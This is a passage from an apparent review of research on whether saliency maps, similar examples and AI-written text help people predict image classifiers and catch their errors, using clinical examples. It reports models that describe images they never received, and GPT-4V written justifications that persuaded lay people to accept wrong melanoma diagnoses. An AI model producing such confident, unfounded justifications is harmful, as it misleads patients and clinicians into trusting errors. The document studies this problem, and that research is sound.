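A reader can't tell from a fluent description of a lesion whether the model based its answer on the lesion in the photograph or reached the answer another way and wrote a description to fit. Asking for more detail doesn't help, because the descriptions of missing images were detailed too. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use the images they receive.

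An ordinary CNN can't classify an image without its pixels, so mirages don't affect its class scores. Mirages are a risk when a separate model writes the explanation, as GPT-4o does in LLEXICORP.

Readers can't recognize a mirage from the answer alone, but they can detect it by comparing what the model writes with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does. Developers can also train models to decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that this training cut the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model, but the models also refused to answer about some valid images. The trained models produced no mirages for blank images, and most of the remaining mirages came from incorrect images of the expected type. A clinic should therefore test written explanations with another patient's photograph as well as a blank image. If the text still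 describes bleeding when the photograph shows a healthy eye, the description did not come from the photograph.

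## Can people predict the classifier after seeing its explanations?

Even if a saliency map shows exactly what the classifier used, a nurse may still be unable to predict what it will do with the next patient. Simulatability experiments test whether explanations help people make such predictions. Two groups study example images along with the classifier's outputs, but only one group sees explanations. If that group predicts the outputs for new images more accurately, its members learned something about the classifier from the explanations.

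The strictest version of the test hides the explanations while people predict the classifier's outputs. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives an extreme example of why this matters. Suppose a network detects birds, and its explanation map always highlights the upper half of the picture when it detects one and the lower half when it doesn't. People who could see the map could predict every output without knowing anything about how the network recognises birds. Hiding the maps also suits the nurse's question, because she wants to know how the classifier will handle new patients.

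Participants' knowledge of what the pictures show can also inflate the scores. In two of their three tasks, Colin and colleagues therefore chose images so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A participant who only recognised the animal would then match the classifier's output half of the time, rather than 95% of the time, as in the earlier example.

People can feel they understand a classifier and be wrong, so asking them whether they understand can mislead, although it is much easier than testing their predictions. Bhusal and colleagues, who also asked about trust, had students rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues taught graduates in information technology to read saliency maps, using a text, comprehension questions and two practice trials. Afterwards, 96% agreed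 that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with such maps. But when they then predicted which photographs a classifier would get right, they were wrong 37% of the time with the best of three kinds of map and about 40% of the time with the worst.

### Choosing the stronger of two networks

In the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues gave untrained users an easier task, which was to judge which of two networks seemed more reliable. They compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both CNNs had classified correctly, so people could tell the networks apart only by their maps. On each trial, online workers saw one map from each network and rated the pair on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The 54 workers' ratings averaged 1.27 when the maps combined Grad-CAM with guided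 backpropagation, and 1.00 when they came from guided backpropagation alone.

Workers who got nothing from the maps should have averaged about 0, so the maps did help them identify the better network. But they compared only one pair of networks, which had different designs, and the better one may just have produced neater maps. Guided backpropagation also led people to the right answer, although its maps barely change when someone scrambles the network's weights. A person can also rank two networks correctly without being able to predict the outputs of either.

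In a companion test of whether people could read the maps, 43 workers saw photographs that each contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind a map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with the combined maps and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation.

### Predicting hits, misses and wrong labels

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict a network's individual outputs, and paid a bonus for each correct prediction. The network could detect 20 kinds of object, but the questions covered only cats and horses. For each of 14 test photographs, participants saw 12 similar training photographs. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants also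 saw saliency maps for the training photographs, made by layer-wise relevance propagation. No participant saw a map for a test photograph.

People who had seen maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who had not. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and on 14 photographs it amounts to less than one extra correct answer. Bar charts of the class scores made no significant difference.

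The participants were much worse at predicting the network's errors than its correct detections. Across all groups, they correctly predicted the output for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network found the animal, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for the errors, but these are also below 50%. People expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. The researchers had picked photographs with middling scores, so these were harder to predict than most. The maps may also have helped little with misses, because a map for an animal that the network failed to detect usually highlights very little.

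The maps changed which features people thought the network used. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% among those who did not. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or the colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole image, such as contrast, even when these matter.

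Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested only whether people could predict a classifier's errors. They showed online workers a photograph with its correct label, told them that a computer had misidentified it, and asked them to choose which of five labels the computer had given. Some workers also saw five maps of that photograph, made by three methods. This test was easier than one with the maps hidden, because the maps explained the output that people had to guess.

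The maps made people worse at predicting the classifier in two experiments with 150 participants in total. In the first, participants picked the right option 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them, though the two conditions used different photographs. In the second, separate groups saw the same 200 photographs, and accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

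The drop in people's accuracy came from two kinds of network error. When the network had apparently confused two things that look alike, accuracy in the second experiment fell from 84% to 66%. When it had apparently relied on the surroundings, such as reporting a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none, accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. The other four options were random picks from the remaining ImageNet labels, so people could easily spot a look-alike by considering the whole picture. One of the maps blacked out 80% of the picture, which may have made this harder. Seeing five maps together may also have confused people who could have used one.

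### Where maps helped

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones shown without explanations. The researchers compared six kinds of saliency map with no map. They also tested a map that marks eye-catching parts of the picture and ignores the network, to check whether having any map made people pay more attention.

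They score an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{P\bigl(\psi_E(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi_0(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image, $\psi_E(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied images with explanations, and $\psi_0(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same images without them. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In the last round of the first task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without maps, so the utility was 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34.

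The first task used a network that tells wolves from huskies by the background. The second used a network that sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily distinguish by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused. The table shows the utility over all three rounds, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over showing no map.

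| Map studied | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps can therefore teach people with no machine learning training to predict a network's decisions, and sometimes the gain is large. But the best method differed between the wolf and leaf tasks, and no method helped with the fox task. A clinic therefore couldn't assume that a method that did well in this table would work on retinal images.

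### An explanation built to give the answer away

When maps fail to help, the maps may be poor or people may be unable to use them. Im and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by making an ideal map, which they call an oracle. They drew it by simple rules from the network's output, so that it would point to the right answer more clearly than any real method could. If people did no better with the oracle, better maps would probably not be enough.

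Forty-three people with some experience of machine learning took part, but one was excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. The others did two tasks about networks that detect buses and trains. In the first, they compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train", so the second network was really a car detector. After studying 32 examples, participants answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to be right about a particular photograph, and three about which one a company should use.

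In the second task, participants saw a photograph, one network's output for it, and a copy with a large blurred rectangle. They had to predict whether the blur would change the output. The rectangle was 60% of the photograph's width and height, so it covered 36% of the image.

For the first task, if the network had reported a bus or train, the oracle marked a vehicle, or some rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If the network had reported nothing, the oracle marked some other object. When both networks gave the same output, the map of the more confident one was brighter. Suppose a photograph shows a train and a man on the platform. If the first network's map marks the man and the second's marks the train, the second network reported the train. Someone who worked out these rules could answer every question about a photograph correctly.

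For the blurring task, the oracle highlighted the vehicle when the network had reported one and placed highlights at random when it hadn't. This was meant to show that blurring most of a bus may change the output, but that blurring has no effect when the network has found no vehicle.

Each participant belonged to one of seven groups of five to seven people. One group saw no maps. Each of the other six saw one kind of map, either with the examples only or with the test photographs as well.

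| Maps | Choosing between networks | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference closest to significance was for people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout. They did worse than the group without maps, choosing the right network 48.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw the same maps only with the examples had the best result in the table, so much of the variation may be noise, given how small the groups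 were.

The published margins of error are around 10 percentage points. Their size suggests they were calculated by treating every answer as independent, which would make them too narrow if some people were better at the task than others. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the oracle helps moderately. It does show that people won't reliably find the answer even when the map contains it, at least if nobody tells them how to read the map.

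Participants' comments show why. One person who saw the oracle throughout used it almost as intended, guessing that the second network was right whenever the first one's map marked a car. Another decided that one network preferred smooth lines and the other a mixture of smooth lines and odd shapes. A third thought a network looked for long horizontal smears. The last two guesses have nothing to do with the rules, though they are reasonable guesses about coloured patches on a photograph.

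### Describing a classifier and predicting it

Im and colleagues also asked people to describe the networks in their own words, and report that explanations helped them do so more accurately. That holds for only one of the two tasks and only for the oracle. The percentages they publish correspond to small numbers of people:

| Fact that people mentioned | No maps | SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | Oracle |
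|---|---|---|---|
| One of the networks mistakes cars for buses or trains | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 12 |
| Blurring never turns "absent" into "present" | 5 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 4 of 12 |

The first row is weak evidence that the oracle drew attention to the problem with cars. The second row is stronger evidence that the maps did harm. Nearly everyone without maps noticed a simple pattern in the outputs, but most people with maps missed it and wrote about windows, streaks of colour and the angle of the vehicle instead.

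It makes sense that knowing about the cars didn't raise people's scores much. Only about three of the 12 test photographs in that task contained a car and no bus or train, which is where the fact is most directly useful. To predict the other answers, people also needed to know how each network handled crowds, distant trains and empty stations. A true statement about a classifier may apply to only a few of the cases its user will meet.

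The blurring task shows the opposite problem. The fact covered many cases, but people still didn't benefit from knowing it. Half of the test photographs contained no bus or train. If the network called most of these "absent", someone who applied the rule to them and guessed on the rest would have scored around 75%. The group without maps averaged 56.9%, although five of its six members had stated the rule. They either didn't apply it consistently or did worse than guessing on the remaining photographs.

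People also worked differently when they had maps during the test. Of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples, seven said they compared the new photograph with similar ones they had studied. Only one of the 18 who had maps throughout said this, and three described only reading the map. Having a map during the test seems to encourage people to interpret the new photograph instead of recalling what the classifier did before.

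A larger experiment found the same gap in a task where people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy lines instead of images. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap marked where the real one was. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback on how a simulated AI had classified them, then predicted its answer for 20 more. The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test but didn't reveal the answer, because they showed only the position.

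Among the 51 people whose heatmaps were always correct, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. Only 12 of these 23 could name the rule the AI used. Nine named something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who named the rule, 12 predicted at least 80%. In a second group, whose heatmaps were slightly misplaced, 17 people named the rule but only eight of them predicted at least 80%.

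The nurse might predict the classifier's outputs well without being able to explain how she does it, much as people recognise a face they couldn't describe. She might also correctly explain how the classifier works and still fail to predict its next output.

### Automatic scores and human benefit

Developers usually choose between explanation methods by faithfulness scores such as deletion, because these need no participants. Colin and colleagues compared the deletion and utility scores of the six methods they tested and found no clear relationship. Some of the least useful methods for the wolf and leaf images were among the most faithful. The deletion scores also did not indicate that maps would be useless for the fox images.

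Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch among Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. Each of their 166 participants worked with one method and 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated the network's percentage accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

People shown Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME explanations did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction, but Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy best. Their estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation users and 21.3 for LIME users. Grad-CAM users also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Yet guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, while Grad-CAM did best on only two.

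Within each method, some automatic measures of the maps were associated with how good people's estimates were. Estimates were better for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation when the maps fell more squarely on the object. Estimates were worse for Grad-CAM and LIME when the maps changed less after the image was slightly altered, the opposite of what Kares and colleagues expected. These associations rest on just 12 classes. Because everyone saw maps of some kind, the study can't show whether any of the three methods was better than showing no map.

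It would be wrong to conclude that faithfulness doesn't matter. Real methods also differ in sharpness, colour and clutter, any of which could hide its effect. Baer and colleagues removed these differences by varying only how much of the heatmap covered the true position:

| Overlap with the true position | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

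Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse with an overlap of 70% or 55% than with fully correct heatmaps, but the difference between 85% and 100% could be chance. Scores fell mostly because fewer people worked out the rule. With fully correct heatmaps, one cluster of participants scored high and another scored near chance. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. Incorrect heatmaps can therefore prevent people from learning the rule, and many people don't learn it even from correct ones. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether bad heatmaps were worse than none.

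Participants' own opinions were a poor guide to how well they could predict the classifier. With an overlap of 55%, their predictions were close to guessing, yet 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. A clinic that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily miss that its explanations had stopped working.

### People who don't know the subject

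Most of these experiments used cats, buses and other things that everyone recognises. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, examined what happens when people don't know the subject. They showed 96 English speakers a CNN's classifications of handwritten numerals, some in the familiar Arabic script and some in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each classification appeared with three similar training examples. Participants judged whether the classification was correct rather than predicting it.

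Participants identified 77% of the errors in the familiar numerals but only 43% in the Kannada ones. They recognised correct readings almost every time for familiar numerals and 90% of the time for Kannada. People who can't read Kannada don't know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and three examples weren't enough for them to learn this. Participants nonetheless rated the examples as slightly more helpful for misread Kannada numerals than for misread familiar ones, and their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the scripts.

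Everyone saw the examples, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have done even worse without them. But its results suggest that findings from pictures of cats and buses may not apply to medicine. A nurse who isn't trained to read retinal images can't judge the right answer on her own, and a similar image or a highlighted spot means less to her than to a specialist.

### AI models as participants

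Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and groups of six are too small to support many conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether AI models that process text and images could stand in for the participants. They adapted five earlier human studies, ran each with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across individual models.

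A model doesn't have to score like a person to rank explanations like one. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model is certain to put explanations $i$ and $j$ in the right order if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In the experiment with cats and horses, people scored 60.7% with maps and 55.1% without, a gap of 5.6 points. If a model used in place of people did 25 points better than they did in both conditions, it would still score higher with maps. If it did 24 points better with maps and 30 points better without, it would score 84.7% and 85.1%, reversing the order. Saliency maps often improve people's scores by only about this much, so a model used to test them is especially likely to give the wrong result.

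The average is also less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. A random order of three agrees with the human order to some degree half of the time and matches it exactly one time in six. None of the five studies concerned an image classifier. The models would also have to lack the knowledge that the real users lack, so results from a model that can read Kannada don't show how people unable to read it will cope. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models alongside tests with people, for example to decide which explanations are worth testing.

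### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree largely because knowing which part of an image the network used is enough to tell why it gave its answer in some of them but not in others. It is enough in the wolf and husky experiment, where there are only two classes and the single cue is in the background. Someone who sees the background highlighted in several photographs can look at the background of the next one and predict the network's answer.

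The fox task also has only two classes, so having few classes isn't enough to make saliency maps useful. People probably needed to know which feature of the highlighted region mattered, and a saliency map doesn't show that. Colin and colleagues checked this by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more similar, and the regions in the fox photographs were very similar for every method. With only three tasks, though, some other difference between them could be responsible.

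Predicting a classifier is harder when it has more classes, because the user has to know why the network preferred one answer to many others. That may be why, in an experiment by Akula and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps helped students much less than fault-lines, which list the features that would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

The bus and train experiment seems not to fit, since it had two classes, one obvious flaw and a map designed to expose it, but its groups were too small to detect a gain the size of SmoothGrad's eight points in the last round with the leaves. People also had to work out what the oracle's highlighted rectangle or random scatter meant, whereas the meaning of a highlighted background is obvious.

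The nurse's classifier only decides whether or not to refer a patient, but its task may be more like the fox task than the wolf task. If the network reacts to a dark edge that appears in badly lit photographs, a map could teach her to expect errors when she sees that edge. If it confuses two kinds of small spot on the retina, the map will mark the spot in both cases and won't help her predict which patients the classifier gets wrong.

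## Do explanations help people catch the classifier's mistakes?

A person who reviews a classifier's outputs sees the image and the answer together, so she has to notice when the answer is wrong rather than predict it. An explanation can help her if it looks less convincing when the classifier is wrong. If it looks equally convincing either way, it may persuade her to accept a mistake she would otherwise have caught.

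Average accuracy can hide overreliance, so an experiment has to report people's accuracy separately for cases where the classifier was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Lay people and a mole classifier

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported both figures for skin photographs in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives figures from that version, and they match those in the preprint.

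Participants first learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border, and practised on two examples. Each then judged 12 photographs from a pool where half showed melanomas. The classifier was a vision transformer rather than a CNN. The researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on exactly 10 of the 12, close to its usual accuracy.

Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, three similar training images with the predicted label, or a short text by GPT-4V, a model that processes images and text. About half of the participants judged each photograph alone and then again with the classifier's help. The rest had the help from the start, then reconsidered their answer without it.

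The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the classifier's help. The figures appear to come from the people who judged alone first.

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
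| Prediction and text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The averages follow from the other two columns. The classifier was right on 10 photographs out of 12, so for the text the calculation is

$$\tfrac{10}{12} \times 13.4 \;-\; \tfrac{2}{12} \times 21.1 \;=\; 11.2 - 3.5 \;=\; 7.7$$

The same calculation gives 4.7 for the prediction alone, 5.4 for the maps and 6.3 for the similar images, all close to the reported values. Text has the best average only because the classifier was usually right. Reviewers are needed for the two photographs it got wrong, and people given text did worst on those.

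### Deference can look like good judgement

An average gain of this size requires no ability to spot errors. Suppose someone switches to the classifier's answer in a share $s$ of the cases where the two disagree, with no idea which of them is right. There are only two possible answers, so every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. If she is right a fraction $a$ of the time on her own, the classifier is right a fraction $p$ of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, her accuracy changes by

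$$s\,\bigl[\,p(1-a) - (1-p)\,a\,\bigr] \;=\; s\,(p - a)$$

A person who blindly defers to the classifier when they disagree gains accuracy whenever the classifier is more accurate than she is. The lay participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and the classifier 83.3%, a difference of 13.6 points. Someone who blindly deferred in half of all disagreements would gain 6.8 points, more than people gained with maps or similar images.

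The participants may not have followed the classifier quite that blindly. By the same rule, accuracy would rise by 15 points when the classifier was right and fall by 35 points when it was wrong, but the actual losses were smaller relative to the gains. People may have rejected some of the classifier's errors, or the photographs it got wrong may have been hard for people too, so that fewer of their own answers were correct to begin with. In either case, the explanations weren't the reason, since accuracy fell least among the people who saw no explanations.

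In this experiment, explanations increased both the gains from right predictions and the losses from wrong ones. If they had helped people tell the two apart, the losses would have shrunk. Assuming the gains and losses stayed the same, a classifier would have to be about 63% accurate for its help to break even when it gives only a prediction, and 61% to 62% accurate when it adds one of the three kinds of explanation. People with explanations followed the classifier more often, but they were hardly any better at choosing when to follow it.

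The ranking of the formats is less certain than it looks in the table. Each combination of format and order had about 78 people, and each person saw only two wrong predictions. The only significant difference between text and the bare prediction was in the gap between text's effect when the classifier was right and its effect when the classifier was wrong (p = 0.035). Maps and similar images didn't differ significantly from the bare prediction. The experiment therefore gives fairly weak evidence that text makes overreliance worse, and no sign that any of the explanations reduces it.

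With the classifier's help, people judged 75.8% of the photographs correctly. In a set of 12 photographs, that is about 9.1 correct answers, compared with 8.4 for people alone and 10 for the classifier alone. A clinic that used these people as reviewers would have got about one fewer correct answer per 12 photographs than if it had let the classifier decide.

The review would also have done little for the most dangerous cases. The classifier's help raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles, which meant fewer false alarms, but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

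### How a text persuades

The classifier made each diagnosis. GPT-4V then received the photograph and the classifier's label, with instructions to justify that label briefly using the warning signs visible in the picture. The instructions did not give it the option to disagree. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign and would have applied that rule themselves, so the text may have seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

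According to Xu and colleagues, the texts rarely described signs that weren't there, but more often mentioned signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A phrase like "irregular border" can change how a reader sees an ambiguous edge.

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, people given text improved by about 11 points more than people given maps and 9 points more than people given similar images. They apparently didn't notice, or didn't mind, that the text was poor. When the classifier was wrong and the explanation was good, people given text lost 12 points more than people given maps. Better text would therefore not solve the problem, and might make it worse.

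Text also affected people's confidence. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News account of the study, Zewe reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them. A clinic that rechecked only the cases in which the reviewer felt unsure would miss these errors.

Xu and colleagues also studied participants they called deferential, whose correct answers were all on photographs that the classifier got right. Before seeing any predictions, these participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but the result follows partly from the definition. Participants could show independence only on the two photographs that the classifier got wrong, and someone with poor judgement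 could easily get both wrong without deferring to it.

### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses, a much harder task than choosing between two labels. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the classifier's prediction, 21.6 when it came with Grad-CAM maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text. This order is the reverse of the lay results, but the differences between the formats were not statistically significant.

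When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that medical knowledge protects against bad advice. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows. A less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

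The result is weaker than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the classifier's different wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected. Measuring accuracy alone misses this deference, which matters to the patient if the new diagnosis leads to a more harmful treatment.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. Deference was 6.7 percentage points less common among the physicians than among the students, and 7.3 points less common among people who knew more about skin disease. This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people, but it uses the same definition of deference, so a physician could avoid being classed as deferential just by knowing one more diagnosis.

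The classifier also performed better in the experiment than it would have in a clinic, because the researchers picked photographs so that it would be correct on about 79% of them. Its actual balanced accuracy, which gives each disease equal weight, was 47.8% on the four diseases the experiment focused on. The large gains show how much an accurate classifier could help these physicians, but this one would have helped them less.

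Text explanations did help the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if their diagnoses don't improve, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague.

People who are more accurate to begin with provide a better test. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which an AI had suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays, participants saw only the suggestion. For the rest, they also saw a Grad-CAM map, a text explanation, or both.

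Text explanations led to significant overreliance among these trained people, which makes it less likely that medical knowledge reliably protects against it. The text came from a model built on the same CNN that made the suggestions and trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so the problem is not limited to GPT-4V or the instructions Xu and colleagues gave it. Overreliance fell when a map accompanied the text, and this combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation.

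Kayser and colleagues also had radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of whether the diagnosis was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested collapsed lung tissue, and its poor explanation helped people notice the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the explanation was largely correct, and people tended to agree with the diagnosis. Poor explanations of correct suggestions made people less accurate. People seem to have judged the diagnosis by the quality of the explanation, which works only if good explanations come with correct diagnoses.

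Specialists may benefit more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists, who diagnosed melanoma using the classifier's predictions with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared. The improvement is statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. A clinic cannot tell from overall accuracy or trust whether its dermatologists caught more of the classifier's errors.

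### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Experiments on ordinary photographs had found signs of the same problem years earlier. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs with a CNN's label and confidence score and asked whether each label was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a similar method called extremal perturbation, or three similar training images from the predicted class. One group saw a map, made without the classifier, that marked the most eye-catching object.

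The researchers compared people with a simple automatic rule, which accepted a label if the network's confidence was at least 55%, or 50% for dogs, and rejected it otherwise. On an ordinary mix of everyday photographs, the rule was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with the best kind of map were right 88.8% of the time. Human review was therefore more accurate than the rule on these photographs, and maps seem to have helped the reviewers.

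Some of the help may have had little to do with the network. Even people shown the map that didn't depend on the classifier beat the rule by at least about six points. That map could have helped by directing attention to the right object, or by making people more sceptical, since this group rejected labels more often than the others.

When the photographs showed dogs and people had to judge the breed, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People with the confidence score were right about 76% of the time, whether or not they also had a map. Most of them could recognize a teapot but couldn't tell breeds of mountain dog apart. Only the group with similar images beat the rule, at 82.9%.

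This seems to recommend similar images for tasks that people don't know well. But the participants had actually judged a much harder set of photographs, in which two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of these errors came from photographs that the researchers had altered very slightly to mislead the network. The figures above are estimates for an ordinary mix without altered photographs. On the harder set, the average accuracy was as follows:

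| What people saw with the label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For dogs, similar images ranked best when most of the classifier's labels were right but nearly worst when most were wrong. In the second case, people who had them did significantly worse than people with no explanation. Deference to the classifier would produce this reversal, because people who defer accept wrong labels as well as right ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations did accept the labels more often, except for the group shown a map that didn't depend on the classifier. But for everyday objects, similar images helped on both kinds of set, because people could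 see, for example, that the bird in the photograph lacked the colours of the birds beside it.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers, using images of everyday objects. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups are tiny, but the results don't suggest that knowing how a map works makes it easier to catch errors with one.

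*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM maps and prototype networks, on nearly 1,000 people. They tended to find the explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong. The explanations of right and wrong predictions didn't differ enough for people to tell them apart, so even a careful reviewer couldn't use them to catch mistakes.

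In *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* (2020), 33 people worked in person with a classifier that explained its decisions with examples. People using the classifier and its explanations made much better decisions than either the people or the classifier alone. By contrast, the lay people in the mole study did worse with the classifier than the classifier did by itself. But the 2020 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of combining people with a classifier. An explanation that is hard to understand may also lead to misplaced trust, according to the paper.

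### Why an explanation makes a wrong answer easier to accept

One cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the classifier is competent. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with the answers of a simulated classifier, which was right either 95% or 70% of the time. One group saw hand-drawn explanations that highlighted the animal's eyes, ears or snout, a second saw hand-drawn explanations that highlighted the background or a patch of fur, and a third saw no explanations.

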